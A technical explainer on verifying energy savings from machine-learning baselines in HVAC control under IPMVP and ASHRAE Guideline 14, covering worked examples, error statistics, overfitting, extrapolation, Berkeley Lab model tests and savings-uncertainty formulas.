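# Verifying machine-learning energy baselines under building performance measurement protocols

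## Energy savings, baselines and controllers that learn

Measurement and verification (M&V) is the planning, metering and analysis that establishes how much energy a project in a building saved. The project, which engineers call an energy conservation measure or just "the measure", might be new insulation, a better chiller or, increasingly, software that runs the heating and cooling. The result usually has financial consequences, since a contractor's fee or a tradable government certificate may depend on it. Savings can't be metered directly, because a meter records what the building used with the measure in place, and nobody can run the same week again without it. The *Guide to measurement and verification of energy efficiency projects in Australia* (NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water, 2024) describes savings as "the absence of energy use".

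A baseline model estimates how much energy the building would otherwise have used. Two documents guide most of the people who build one. The Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO), a non-profit, owns and maintains the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, publishes Guideline 14. Both have long been used for baselines that an engineer fits once and then leaves unchanged. Baselines that retrain themselves inside the control software whose savings they measure are newer.

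### The savings equation

EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, in the public-comment draft that preceded the current edition, has the general equation in this form:

Savings = baseline energy − reporting-period energy ± routine adjustments ± non-routine adjustments

Baseline energy is what the building used over some period before the measure, often a year. Reporting-period energy is what it used afterwards, over the period the savings report covers. If nothing else had changed between the two periods, subtracting reporting-period energy from baseline energy would give the savings.

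Routine adjustments account for factors that are expected to vary, such as outdoor temperature or a factory's output. These independent variables are inputs to the baseline model. California's Judicial Council recently used NASA's solar and meteorological data to separate the effect of weather from the savings in its buildings. In *California judicial facilities verify energy savings with NASA data*, Freedman (2026) reported in November that NASA had recognised the council for this work.

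Non-routine adjustments account for changes in factors that the model leaves out because they were expected to stay constant, such as floor area or the number of weekly shifts. EVO calls these static factors. When one changes for reasons unrelated to the measure, an engineer works out the effect separately and corrects the savings.

All of this requires measured data. Suppose a consultant estimates that new lamps will cut demand by 10 kW, assumes 2,500 hours of use a year and reports 25,000 kWh saved. Under the Australian guide, this calculation isn't M&V, because no one measured anything.

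### A small example

Take an invented office with electric heating. Before the measure, on five days with average outdoor temperatures of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 °C, it used 302, 261, 213, 183 and 141 kWh. The straight line that best fits those points, by least squares, is

E = 300 − 10T

where E is the day's energy in kWh and T is the average outdoor temperature in °C. Every degree colder costs another 10 kWh. Among the whole-building models that ASHRAE recommends, this is the simplest one with temperature in it: E = C + B1(T), with C a constant and B1 the slope.

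The owner now installs a new control system. On the next three days the temperature averages 2, 6 and 10 °C and the meter records 246, 210 and 174 kWh, a total of 630 kWh. For the same temperatures, the line gives 280, 240 and 200 kWh, a total of 720 kWh. This total is the adjusted baseline, the model's prediction under the conditions of the reporting period. The savings are 720 − 630 = 90 kWh, or 12.5% of the adjusted baseline.

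Raw meter readings would have shown savings of only 30 kWh, since three average baseline days used 660 kWh and the three later days used 630 kWh. The other 60 kWh comes from the routine adjustment, because the later days were 2 °C colder on average and each degree adds 10 kWh per day. If a tenant had meanwhile plugged in servers that drew 10 kWh a day, a non-routine adjustment would add another 30 kWh and bring the savings to 120 kWh, since the building had no servers in the baseline period.

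The 90 kWh is what EVO calls avoided energy, meaning savings under the weather that actually occurred. EVO's other method, normalised savings, restates both periods under one fixed set of conditions, such as a typical year's weather. That usually takes a second model, fitted to the reporting period. In the invented office, the three later days lie on the line E = 264 − 9T. On a typical winter day of 4 °C, the baseline gives 260 kWh and the new line 228 kWh, a saving of 32 kWh, compared with the 30 kWh a day that the owner actually avoided. Three days is far too few for a real calculation. EVO allows normalised savings only after a full cycle of reporting-period data, which for a heated building generally means a year. Normalised figures don't vary with the weather, so they are easier to compare with a forecast or another measure.

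Researchers make similar calculations in field trials. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a residential trial, fitted separate lines of daily electricity use against outdoor temperature for the existing control and two advanced controllers. Each degree drop in outdoor temperature added 5.25 kWh a day under the existing control, 4.29 under model predictive control and 4.14 under reinforcement learning. The estimated savings were 18% for model predictive control (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 31%) and 21% for reinforcement learning (roughly 3% to 38%). Both intervals are wide.

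### IPMVP and Guideline 14

IPMVP is a framework consisting of a shared vocabulary, six principles (accurate, complete, conservative, consistent, relevant, transparent) and four options for determining savings. Project teams decide the remaining details in an M&V plan written for the particular building.

To pick an option, the team first draws a measurement boundary, the line around the equipment or building whose energy use counts.

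| Option | Boundary | Where the numbers come from | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The affected equipment | Measurement of the key parameter, estimates for the others | Lighting: measure the power draw, estimate the hours |
| B | The affected equipment | Measurement of energy use, or of everything needed to compute it | Variable-speed drive on a pump |
| C | The whole facility | Facility meters and a baseline model | Several measures at once |
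| D | All or part of the facility | A simulation calibrated to measured data | New building with no "before" |

Software that controls a whole building's heating and cooling tends to fall under Option C because its effects are spread throughout the building. Under that option, EVO's rule of thumb is that with monthly bills alone, savings must typically exceed 10% of baseline energy to be confidently distinguished from unexplained variation. Smaller savings may be detectable with hourly or daily readings and more advanced algorithms, which is a good part of the appeal of machine learning in this field.

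A narrower boundary cuts the noise and brings a different problem. Suppose a controller runs only a few rooms of a large building and lets them cool down in winter. Heat then leaks in from the rooms next door, whose own heating works harder, outside the boundary. EVO calls such spillovers interactive effects and expects the team to estimate them, or at least to show that they are small. Two papers from 2026 address partial control of this kind, and their titles are blunt about its consequences: *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026). (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

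Guideline 14 is closer to a technical manual. Its three approaches (retrofit isolation, whole building and calibrated simulation) correspond to IPMVP's options. It has annexes on uncertainty and regression, and it sets numerical limits on a baseline model's errors. The whole-building models that ASHRAE recommends can each be written as a one-line equation, and they range from a constant to a five-parameter temperature curve and a model with several variables.

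Contracts cite particular editions of the protocol, so it matters which one applies. The protocol began in 1996 as a North American document and took its present name a year later. EVO's *Activity Report* dates the release of *IPMVP Core Concepts 2022* to March 2022, and EVO's library still offered it as the current text in August 2026. That edition came out of a five-year review, so another revision may come soon. A companion guide on "advanced M&V", which includes newer modelling methods, was still in preparation at the end of 2024.

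In June 2026, the web store of the American National Standards Institute listed ASHRAE Guideline 14-2023 (ASHRAE, 2023) as the most recent edition. Users of the first printing also need two later sheets. ASHRAE (2024) corrected a misprint in the limit on a regression model's net bias, from 0.005% to 0.5%. ASHRAE (2025) revised the purpose and scope and changed the title to *Measurement and Verification of Energy, Demand, and Water Savings*.

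Both documents become binding only when a contract or programme adopts them, and ASHRAE describes conformance to its guidelines as "completely voluntary". Under EVO's model contract wording, the parties determine savings by "current best practice, as defined in IPMVP Core Concepts". The wording can also name the option and the person who approves the M&V plan. In an energy performance contract, where payment depends on results, EVO wants the parties to agree the plan as part of the final contract approval or before the measure is installed. EVO's *Adherence with IPMVP* also requires that the plan name the edition it follows, that all stakeholders approve the plan, and that someone review the savings reports against it. In January 2025, EVO published a separate guide for owners about to sign a contract with guaranteed savings.

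Public bodies do something similar. New South Wales and Victoria have schemes that let businesses use M&V of their savings to earn certificates they can sell. The Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal power agency, directs M&V through its own set of ten documents, including the *Measurement & Verification (M&V) Protocol Selection Guide and Example M&V Plan*. The City of Edmonton's *Measurement & Verification General Guidelines* (2021) include sample projects for IPMVP's options.

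### When the controller learns, and the baseline too

An ordinary building controller follows fixed rules, such as turning the heating on below 20 °C and off above 22 °C. A learning controller uses a model it has built from data. *Towards Machine Learning-based Model Predictive Control for HVAC Control in Multi-Context Buildings* (2025) describes one common version. At each step, the model predicts how the building would respond to different settings, and the controller picks the settings that best meet a chosen objective, such as using the least energy that still keeps people comfortable. The controller then takes new measurements and repeats the process. Other controllers use reinforcement learning, improving their choices from feedback on the results.

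Savings from a learning controller are awkward to verify because a developer may retrain it many times in a year, whereas new insulation stays the same. Control savings are also easy to lose. The NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water recommends continuing M&V for control upgrades in particular, and gives the example of a new maintenance contractor who doesn't know the energy-saving settings and switches them off. Engineers can also turn a controller off on purpose to compare energy use with and without it.

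A learned baseline replaces the line E = 300 − 10T with a machine-learning model, such as a neural network or a set of boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before). The model predicts the day's energy use from the weather, the day of the week and any other helpful inputs. Savings are still calculated by subtracting measured energy use from the baseline's prediction.

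An embedded baseline is a learned baseline that runs in the control system whose savings it measures, or shares data and code with it. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a self-learning HVAC control system with its own baseline. Its developers fit the baseline only on days when the building's conventional management system was in control, and calculate savings as predicted minus metered use, citing IPMVP's Option C. They tried 295 models from six families, ranging from ordinary linear regression to boosted trees, and ranked them on error, the stability of that error across six successive periods, and bias. One input is the number of degrees by which the day's mean temperature exceeds 20.25 °C, a threshold they found by automated search. With that input, even a linear model has the bent shape of ASHRAE's change-point models, flat in mild weather and rising once cooling starts.

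This work is careful, more so than the work behind many linear baselines. However, the people who built the controller also chose which days and inputs went into the baseline and which candidate model to use.

Projects differ in who is responsible for the baseline and in how much it shares with the controller. Traditionally, an outside consultant or utility fits the baseline model to meter readings and weather data and never touches the control software. The vendor can then retrain its controller every night without changing the baseline.

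Some vendors keep the baseline themselves but as a separate model. ClimaMind, which sells AI control for HVAC systems, offers IPMVP verification as a paid service to customers who need a savings figure for contract settlement or outside review. It says it fixes the boundary and the baseline before deployment and keeps the data and assumptions. The vendor has an interest in the result, but the baseline is fixed and a sceptical customer can hire someone to check it. Many customers probably don't. The Australian guide warns that where an energy services company finances the project, no third party verifies or audits the savings unless someone requests it.

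An embedded baseline is no longer separate from the controller. The baseline model and the controller may share a stream of sensor data, the code that turns raw readings into inputs, or a retraining schedule. Sharing these is practical, mostly because it avoids building and maintaining the same pipeline twice. But it also means that a change made for the controller can unintentionally alter the baseline. If an engineer recalibrates a temperature sensor in the shared data, or a nightly job refits every model in the system, last month's adjusted baseline can come out slightly different when someone runs it again.

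Complexity alone does not rule out a model under EVO's draft, which allows anything from a constant to a set of non-linear equations as long as the mathematics is valid. But the draft's method depends on the parties knowing which model they agreed to. The M&V plan must report the model's coefficients, its error statistics and the range of conditions where it is valid, and that model is then applied to the weather in each reporting period.

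If a retraining run after the signing moves the constant in the invented office's baseline from 300 to 305, the adjusted baseline for the three days rises by 2%, from 720 to 735 kWh. The savings rise by a sixth, from 90 to 105 kWh, and any fee that depends on them rises too, although the building and the meter readings haven't changed. 305 may be the better number, because the new model had more data to learn from. But both sides signed a plan with 300 in it, so it is unclear which number defines the baseline.

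## What the protocols require of a baseline model, and how learned models perform

After the parties agree on which version of a baseline counts, they still need a reason to trust it. EVO mostly asks for disclosure, so that someone else can follow the calculation, while ASHRAE sets numerical limits on the model's errors. Both sets of rules are easier to apply to a one-line equation than to a model with thousands of parts.

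### What EVO asks a modeller to disclose

EVO's public-comment draft allows any valid mathematical technique and sets no pass/fail threshold. A team can defend its choice with error statistics or published statistical literature. If a contract cites the 2022 edition, that edition's wording applies, and it may differ from the draft's.

EVO has stricter documentation requirements. Besides the coefficients, error statistics and valid range, the plan must define every variable and state the expected accuracy of the results. The protocol's transparency principle also requires documentation of the data, their preparation, the algorithms, the software and the assumptions. An outside reviewer should be able to see how the analysis followed the plan. Data preparation is easy to overlook, but dropping two odd weeks in January as outliers may change the cold-weather baseline more than switching algorithms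 would.

Under the draft's rules, the baseline period should cover a full operating cycle, from highest to lowest energy use, and end just before the owner commits to the project. It should include only times for which the team knows what was happening in the building. EVO prefers complete years, since a model built on nine, thirteen or eighteen months gives some seasons too much weight. A team with hourly or daily readings may use fewer months if they represent the whole year.

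### Two ways of being wrong

A model can get the total energy use wrong, or get the total right but individual days wrong. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre, asked about twenty people from utilities, evaluation firms and efficiency programmes which error statistics they found most useful. *Assessment of Automated Measurement and Verification (M&V) Methods* (Granderson, Touzani and colleagues, 2015) reports strong agreement on two of them.

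The normalised mean bias error (NMBE) measures the error in the total:

NMBE = 100 × [Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / N] / ȳ

Here yᵢ is the metered energy in interval i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, N is the number of intervals and ȳ is the average metered energy. Errors in opposite directions cancel. Since N × ȳ is simply the total metered energy, the formula reduces to

100 × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / Σyᵢ

which is what Guideline 14 calls net determination bias. Granderson and colleagues subtract the prediction from the meter reading, so a negative NMBE means that the model predicted too much. Other authors subtract the other way round, and a reader can't tell which without looking at the formula.

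The coefficient of variation of the root mean squared error, CV(RMSE), measures the typical size of the individual errors:

CV(RMSE) = 100 × √[Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / N] / ȳ

Squaring removes the signs, so nothing cancels, and large misses count for more than small ones.

In the invented office, the line E = 300 − 10T misses the five baseline days by +2, +1, −7, +3 and +1 kWh. These errors add up to zero, so the NMBE is 0%. Their squares add up to 64, and average use is 220 kWh, so the CV(RMSE) is 1.6%. Regression textbooks usually divide by N − p instead of N, where p is the number of fitted coefficients, because extra coefficients bring a model closer to its data even when they don't improve the model. With two coefficients and five days, dividing by N − p gives a CV(RMSE) of 2.1%.

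CV(RMSE) also depends on the length of the interval, because errors within a day partly cancel when readings are summed. In the Berkeley Lab tests, the same predictions from one regression model had a median CV(RMSE) of 20.2% for 15-minute readings and 12.7% for daily totals. A CV(RMSE) quoted without its interval is therefore hard to interpret. NMBE is the same at any interval.

### Guideline 14's limits

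The limits in Guideline 14 depend on the kind of model and the compliance path. A modeller on the whole-building prescriptive path meets fixed limits and does not calculate the uncertainty of the savings. On the other paths, the modeller calculates this uncertainty, which should not exceed half of the savings at 68% confidence.

| Kind of baseline | Limit on net bias | Limit on scatter |
|---|---|---|
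| Regression, prescriptive path, 12 months of reporting-period data | 0.5% | CV(RMSE) below 25% (2014 edition) |
| Regression, with an uncertainty calculation | 0.5% | Uncertainty of at most 50% of the savings, at 68% confidence |
| Calibrated simulation, monthly data | ±5% | CV(RMSE) within 15% |
| Calibrated simulation, hourly data | ±10% | CV(RMSE) within 30% |

Granderson and colleagues report the 25% figure as the 2014 edition's limit on errors in the training period. Anyone working to the 2023 edition should check the limit there. The two simulation rows come from Casimirri (2025), *Leveraging ASHRAE 14 Guidelines for Robust Building Energy Modeling/Computer Simulation*. They apply to physics-based simulations of a building, including its walls, fans and schedules. An engineer adjusts such a simulation until its output resembles the utility bills.

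A boosted-tree model is fitted statistically to meter readings, so the limits for regression baselines are a closer match than the simulation limits, even though only the simulation limits mention hourly data. An hourly boosted-tree baseline with a CV(RMSE) of 28% would meet the simulation limit but miss the 25% limit for regression baselines. The simulation limits also allow twenty times as much bias.

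The 0.5% bias limit is the one ASHRAE corrected in May 2024. For a building that uses 1,000,000 kWh a year, it allows a net error of up to 5,000 kWh over the baseline period. An ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term meets the limit automatically because its errors on the training data sum to zero, as in the invented office. Boosted trees trained on squared error usually come close to zero for much the same reason. A neural network whose training stopped early, or a model fitted to the logarithm of energy use, may not. The test can catch a badly fitted model, but most baselines pass it easily.

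In guidance on savings claims from newer M&V software, LBNL (2019) suggested a CV(RMSE) below 25% and an R² above 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in energy use that the model explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

This criterion can reject a usable model. Suppose a data centre's daily use typically varies by 3% around its mean and the model's typical error is 2.5%. The CV(RMSE) is an excellent 2.5%, but R² is only about 0.3 because there was so little variation to explain. LBNL also asked for a plot of the metered data, the fitted model and the independent variables over the baseline period. Such a plot lets a reviewer see if the model fits poorly in one month, such as August, which the summary statistics can hide by averaging over the whole period.

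### Models without a short list of coefficients

The most elaborate temperature curve among ASHRAE's recommended whole-building models has five parameters:

E = C + B₁(B₃ − T)⁺ + B₂(T − B₄)⁺

The raised plus sign means that a bracket counts as zero when it is negative. C is the energy the building uses in mild weather. Heating adds B₁ for every degree below the temperature B₃, and cooling adds B₂ for every degree above B₄. Anyone with these five numbers and a weather record can recompute the adjusted baseline in a spreadsheet. They can also spot implausible values, such as a heating slope with the wrong sign or a cooling threshold of 5 °C.

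A modest boosted-tree model with 500 trees and eight end points on each has 3,500 splits, each with a variable and a threshold, and 4,000 output values. A modeller could print all of this in an appendix to the M&V plan, which would arguably meet the wording of EVO's draft, since it asks for coefficients "or other model elements". But a reviewer would learn little from the appendix, and a neural network's weights are no easier to read.

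ASHRAE's recommended models include neither trees nor neural networks. This probably means only that ASHRAE gives no guidance on them, since ASHRAE (2025) describes its guidelines as covering areas with "a variety of approaches, none of which must be precisely correct". A modeller who uses boosted trees still has to work out how the other requirements apply to such models.

A list of coefficients lets a reviewer reproduce the baseline and judge whether the model is plausible. For a learned model, a frozen copy with its training data and code can serve the first purpose. EVO's draft already requires a plan that relies on a simulation to name the software and its version and to include copies of the input and output files. It accepts proprietary simulation software if the algorithms are transparent and well documented. Extending those rules to learned baselines would be a small step.

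Checking a learned model's plausibility takes more work. A modeller can hold the other inputs fixed, vary the temperature and plot the predictions as a curve, which an engineer can read much as they would the five-parameter curve. But one curve is seldom enough, because a learned model may respond to temperature differently on Mondays and Saturdays, or in humid and dry weather. Some of the statistics that EVO mentions also have no direct counterpart. A t-statistic, for example, compares a coefficient with its uncertainty, and a decision tree has no coefficients.

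The textbook formula for CV(RMSE) divides the sum of squared errors by N − p, the number of readings minus the number of model parameters. If each output value in a boosted-tree model counts as a parameter, a model with 4,000 output values fitted to 365 daily readings makes N − p negative, and the formula can't be used. Statisticians can estimate an effective number of parameters, but there is no single accepted count for boosted trees. It is simpler to measure errors on data that weren't used to fit the model.

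### Why a close fit proves little

A sufficiently flexible model can reproduce any set of readings. In the invented office, a polynomial with terms up to T⁴ passes exactly through all five baseline days. Its CV(RMSE) is 0% and its R² is 1, compared with 1.6% and 0.996 for the straight line. It would meet every limit in the previous table, but it fits the chance variation in those five days as well as the effect of temperature. The office used 7 kWh less on the 8 °C day than the line predicts, perhaps because some people stayed at home, and the polynomial would predict the same low use for every 8 °C day.

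A simple regression with two coefficients has little room to memorise 365 days of data, so a limit on training-period error is a reasonable check on it. A model with thousands of parameters can meet the same limit by memorising the data.

Engineers can also overfit a simulation when they calibrate it by hand. Casimirri describes a simulation of a multi-purpose building that at first had a bias of −7% and a CV(RMSE) of 19% against the 2023 energy records. After ten rounds of adjustment, the figures were 1.5% and 6.3%, and the model counted as calibrated. But the modellers tuned and judged the simulation on the same year of records, so the 6.3% doesn't measure how well it would predict 2024. Much of the improvement may still be real, since the first version greatly overestimated energy use in March and October.

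The usual remedy is to hide part of the data during training and test the model on that part. With meter data, hiding hours at random can make this test too easy. If the 3 p.m. reading is hidden, the training data usually include the 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. readings from the same day, so the model can do well by filling in the gap. It can't do this in the reporting period, because none of that period's readings are in the training data. Hiding continuous blocks of weeks or months comes much closer to the task of predicting the reporting period.

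A developer who compares hundreds of candidates on the same block will pick one that suits it partly by luck, even if the block was properly hidden. The winner's score will then overstate its accuracy. Testing on several successive periods reduces this problem, and the 2026 self-learning system's 295 candidates were tested this way. Keeping a last block unused until the choice is final would deal with it more directly.

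### Outside the training range

The polynomial's predictions are reasonable within the range of its data. For the three reporting days at 2, 6 and 10 °C, it predicts a total of 717 kWh, compared with 720 kWh for the line. At 20 °C, four degrees above the warmest baseline day, it predicts 2 kWh, while the line predicts 100 kWh. At −4 °C it predicts 256 kWh, less than it predicts at 0 °C.

Tree models fail less obviously. A single decision tree fitted to the same five days, with one end point for each, predicts 302 kWh for any temperature below 2 °C. Boosted trees and random forests (averages of many trees grown on random samples of the data) also give constant predictions in extreme cold, because sums and averages of constants are constant. Suppose energy use under the new control system still follows E = 264 − 9T during a cold snap. At −10 °C the office uses 354 kWh. The original line gives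 a baseline of 400 kWh and savings of 46 kWh, but the tree's baseline is still 302 kWh, so the same day appears as a loss of 52 kWh.

The error can also favour the seller. At 20 °C the office uses 84 kWh, and the line gives savings of 16 kWh. The tree predicts 141 kWh, its value for the warmest baseline day, and so gives savings of 57 kWh. The behaviour of neural networks outside the range of their training data is harder to predict. Depending on their activation functions, some continue in a straight line and others level out.

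Straight-line models can also be wrong at extreme temperatures. The office's line predicts negative energy use above 30 °C, and in severe cold the real heaters would eventually reach full power and use less energy than the line predicts. The line's advantage is that anyone can easily see what it will predict at any temperature.

EVO's requirement to report the valid range of each variable works well when there is only one variable. With several, separate ranges may not reveal that the model is extrapolating. A building's baseline year may include days at 33 °C and it may include Sundays, but no Sunday at 33 °C. If the first such Sunday comes in the reporting period, the model is extrapolating even though every input is within its stated range. The more inputs a learned baseline has, the more of these gaps there are. LBNL asks anyone claiming savings to confirm that the baseline data meet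 a coverage requirement. It accepts other ways of assessing coverage if the documentation justifies them, and these could include a check on combinations of inputs.

### The Berkeley Lab tests

The best-documented evidence on how baseline models perform in a year they haven't seen comes from Berkeley Lab. *Accuracy of automated measurement and verification (M&V) techniques for energy savings* (Granderson, Touzani and colleagues, 2016) tested models on 537 commercial buildings that were not known to have had any major efficiency work. The true savings in these buildings should be about zero, so any savings a model estimates are error.

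The researchers had 15-minute electricity readings for each building and outdoor temperatures for its postcode. They trained each model on up to twelve months of data, withheld the next twelve months of meter readings, and had the model predict them from the temperature, date and time. The main results cover only the 441 buildings that had the full two years of data. ASHRAE's competitions in the 1990s used data from three buildings in total.

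The researchers tested ten models. Seven came from outside developers, and some of those were proprietary. The test needs only a model's predictions, so the developers could keep their algorithms private. For a naive comparison, the researchers included a "mean week" model, which ignores temperature and predicts energy use for a Tuesday at 3 p.m. as the average of all earlier Tuesdays at that time. The table shows results for five of the ten models, trained on twelve months of data.

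| Model | Median NMBE | NMBE, middle half of buildings | Median daily CV(RMSE) | Buildings with no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean week | −1.9% | −10.5% to 2.4% | 16.9% | 0 |
| Regression on time of week and temperature | −1.3% | −5.9% to 3.9% | 12.7% | 0 |
| Regression with a term for drift | 0.4% | −3.9% to 5.7% | 11.7% | 7 |
| Random forest and similar trees, combined with mean week | −0.6% | −4.8% to 5.0% | 11.7% | 26 |
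| Nearest neighbours with a linear model | −3.0% | −7.2% to 2.1% | 11.8% | 24 |

Adding temperature to the naive model lowered the median daily CV(RMSE) from 16.9% to 12.7%. A combination of tree methods lowered it by only one more percentage point than this regression and produced no prediction for 26 buildings. The two performed about equally on bias, which matters most for a year's savings, with the middle half of buildings spanning 9.7 percentage points for the regression and 9.8 for the trees. Granderson and colleagues concluded that the ten models mostly performed equally well.

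They were also optimistic about all ten. The median errors are small compared with the savings of 10% or more that projects combining several measures often aim for. But a contract concerns a particular building, where the error may be larger than the median. In a quarter of the buildings, the time-and-temperature regression over-predicted the year's use by more than 5.9%. In a real project, that error would have appeared as savings even if the measure had saved nothing. In another quarter, it under-predicted by more than 3.9%, which would have hidden real savings of that size. Because this is a least-squares model, its bias over the training year would have been about zero, so it would have been well within ASHRAE's limit despite these prediction errors.

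Several features of the tests make the errors look larger than they would be in a well-run project. The models ran automatically, with no engineer to correct for a new tenant or a closed floor. Some buildings may also have become more efficient during the second year, which Granderson and colleagues suggest as a possible reason most models over-predicted. The choice of buildings, however, may have made the errors look smaller. Most were in California or the Washington, DC, area. One of the participating developers supplied the Californian data, on which the models did best, and the researchers acknowledge that the Californian buildings may have been less randomly selected than the others.

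The median daily CV(RMSE), averaged over the ten models, rose from 12.9% to 13.8%, 15.4% and 20.5% as the training period was shortened to nine, six and three months. Three months is roughly one season, so most of the following year's weather is outside the range of the training data. With three months of data, the tree combination under-predicted the year by more than 13.2% in a quarter of the buildings, against 5.1% for the time-and-temperature regression. Flat predictions beyond the training data would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't test for the cause. The tree combination still had a slightly lower median daily error, at 15.9% against 17.2%, so a model that is more accurate for a typical building can also have a higher risk of a large annual error.

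Complex models could do better than they did in these tests, because every model had the same three inputs and flexible methods tend to gain most when there are more, such as occupancy or production. In some cases, different models also performed poorly on different buildings. This is a reason to compare a few candidates, including a simple regression, on each building's own data instead of adopting one method everywhere.

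These results are also about ten years old, and none of the ten was a pretrained time-series model. Such a model is a large neural network, trained on many series from many sources, that can forecast a new building's energy use with little or no fitting. It could help where a building has only a short history. But if the buildings' readings are public, its training data may include the "hidden" year, which would complicate the test. A fair trial would use meter readings recorded after the model's training ended. It would also include something like the time-and-temperature regression, since a method that can't beat it offers little to justify being harder to check.

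### EVO's testing portal

EVO has turned the Berkeley Lab procedure into an online service. A developer downloads a year of hourly electricity readings and temperatures for 367 North American buildings, along with the times and temperatures for a second year. The developer's tool predicts the second year's electricity use, and the portal scores the predictions against the actual readings, which the developer hasn't seen. Access is free but requires EVO's approval. The public list of submissions begins in April 2019 with Berkeley Lab's own time-and-temperature model. By April 2025 it had well over a hundred entries, many of them anonymous.

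This helps buyers choose between tools, particularly when a vendor won't reveal its algorithm. EVO promises only "a general sense of accuracy" and a comparison with other tools. A vendor that presents its score as a certificate for a customer's building is claiming much more than EVO does.

The score summarises results from 367 buildings, not including the customer's. The Berkeley Lab results show that a method with a median bias near 1% can be off by more than 5% in a quarter of cases, and the score doesn't indicate whether a new building will be one of them. The portal also tests a modelling method, while the customer's savings estimate depends on a single model fitted to one building's data, which may include readings from a bad sensor or a few unusual months. If the vendor later retrains that model, the portal score stays the same.

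Repeated submissions are another weakness. Between 23 February and 25 March 2025, ten entries appeared under variants of one name, including "Trend", "Trend 2", "Trend 3" and "Trend 4". This is a legitimate way to improve a tool, but because the 367 buildings stay the same, a developer who adjusts a model after each score gradually tunes it to the hidden year.

The portal's data also include only electricity use, temperature and time. A vendor's embedded baseline may use indoor temperatures, valve positions or equipment schedules from the control system. The vendor would have to remove those inputs to enter the test, so the tested model would differ from the one that calculates the customer's savings.

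## How uncertain the savings from a learned baseline are

A customer whose savings report shows 100,000 kWh needs to know whether the true figure could be 90,000 or 20,000. Engineers who follow Guideline 14 calculate a fractional savings uncertainty, which is the margin of error divided by the savings. For this customer, a margin of 50,000 kWh would be a fractional uncertainty of 50%.

The margin of error depends on the confidence level. At 68% confidence, a sound method's intervals contain the true savings about two times in three. At 95%, they are about twice as wide and should contain the true savings nineteen times in twenty.

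ASHRAE's limit of 50% uncertainty at 68% confidence is lenient. With normally distributed errors, a project at the limit has roughly one chance in six of having saved less than half the reported amount. RMI (2017), a US energy research group, said that owners, financiers and service providers would certainly want stricter criteria. LBNL (2019) left the uncertainty calculation optional but suggested working at 80% to 90% confidence. It rated uncertainty of up to 25% as good and 25% to 50% as possibly acceptable, depending on the project.

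### Errors in a day and in a year

Suppose a baseline model is typically off by 8.6% on a single day. Over a year, its overpredictions and underpredictions partly cancel. If the daily errors were independent, the error in the total would grow only with the square root of the number of days, so after 365 days it would be 8.6% / √365, or 0.45% of the year's energy.

The real error is larger, partly because the model is slightly wrong. If the constant in the invented office's line is 2 kWh too high, so is every daily prediction, and the total after 100 days is 200 kWh too high. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017), written for the Bonneville Power Administration, separates this model error from day-to-day noise. Model error grows in proportion to the number of days, while noise grows with the square root of that number. When the baseline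 and reporting periods are both a year long and have similar weather, the two are equally large. Together they make the error √2 times the noise alone, or 0.64% in this example.

Successive errors also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If half the staff are away for a week and the model has no data on occupancy, it will overestimate energy use on Monday and very likely on Tuesday as well. The modeller learns little more from five such days than from one or two. The usual measure is ρ, the correlation between each day's error and the previous day's. It is 0 when successive errors are unrelated and close to 1 when they are nearly the same.

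The standard correction treats this resemblance as fading geometrically. With ρ = 0.70, errors two days apart have a correlation of 0.49, and errors three days apart 0.34. The variance of a long sum of errors is then larger than it would be for independent errors by a factor of

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Dividing the number of readings n by this factor gives the effective number of independent readings:

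n′ = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ = 0.70, a year of 365 daily readings contains as much information as 64 independent ones, so the error in the year's total rises from 0.64% to about 1.5%.

Autocorrelation is often a sign that the model lacks an input. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) found that adding sunshine to a temperature curve cut the average autocorrelation (ρ) from 0.25 to 0.08 in simulated French homes. Learned baselines can reduce autocorrelation in the same way, since they handle many inputs easily.

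A model that predicts the next day well can also predict the next year badly. Gondian and Thiery fitted a temperature curve to one simulated house, estimating ρ together with the curve's coefficients. The CV(RMSE) for day-ahead predictions, which can use the previous day's error, fell from 7.9% to 6.4%. For long-range predictions, which use only the weather, it rose from 7.9% to 11.7%. Savings estimates depend on the long-range predictions, so a vendor's record of accurate day-ahead forecasts is weak evidence that its baseline is accurate.

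### Guideline 14's formula

Guideline 14 combines these effects in an approximate formula:

ΔE / E = t × 1.26 × CV(RMSE) × √[(n/n′)(1 + 2/n′) / m] / F

- E is the savings and ΔE the margin of error, so ΔE / E is the fractional savings uncertainty.
- t is Student's t-statistic, which sets the confidence level. With a year of daily readings it is about 1 for 68% confidence, 1.65 for 90% and 1.97 for 95%.
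- CV(RMSE) is the baseline model's typical error as a fraction of mean energy use, in the version that divides by n minus the number of model parameters.
- n is the number of readings in the baseline period, and n′ the effective number after the correction for autocorrelation.
- m is the number of readings in the reporting period.
- F is the savings as a fraction of the adjusted baseline.

Anyone programming this from a copy of the 2014 edition should check the formula for ρ, because ASHRAE (2024) corrected a misprint that switched the numerator and denominator. ASHRAE's 2025 addendum to the current edition did not change the uncertainty calculation.

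The number 1.26 comes from two engineers, Agami Reddy and David Claridge, who in 2000 replaced an exact matrix calculation with this shorter formula. The constant accounts for model error. They chose it by numerical trials on linear models and reported that the formula held to within about 10%. If the weather is similar in both periods and errors are independent, the exact factor is close to √(1 + m/n). With a one-year baseline, this equals 1.26 for a reporting period of about seven months, but should be 1.41 for a full year. SBW Consulting's tests on artificial data show the same pattern. For a year of reporting, the formula gave a margin of 203 units where the exact method gave 228, and for 30 days it gave 58 where the exact method gave 48.

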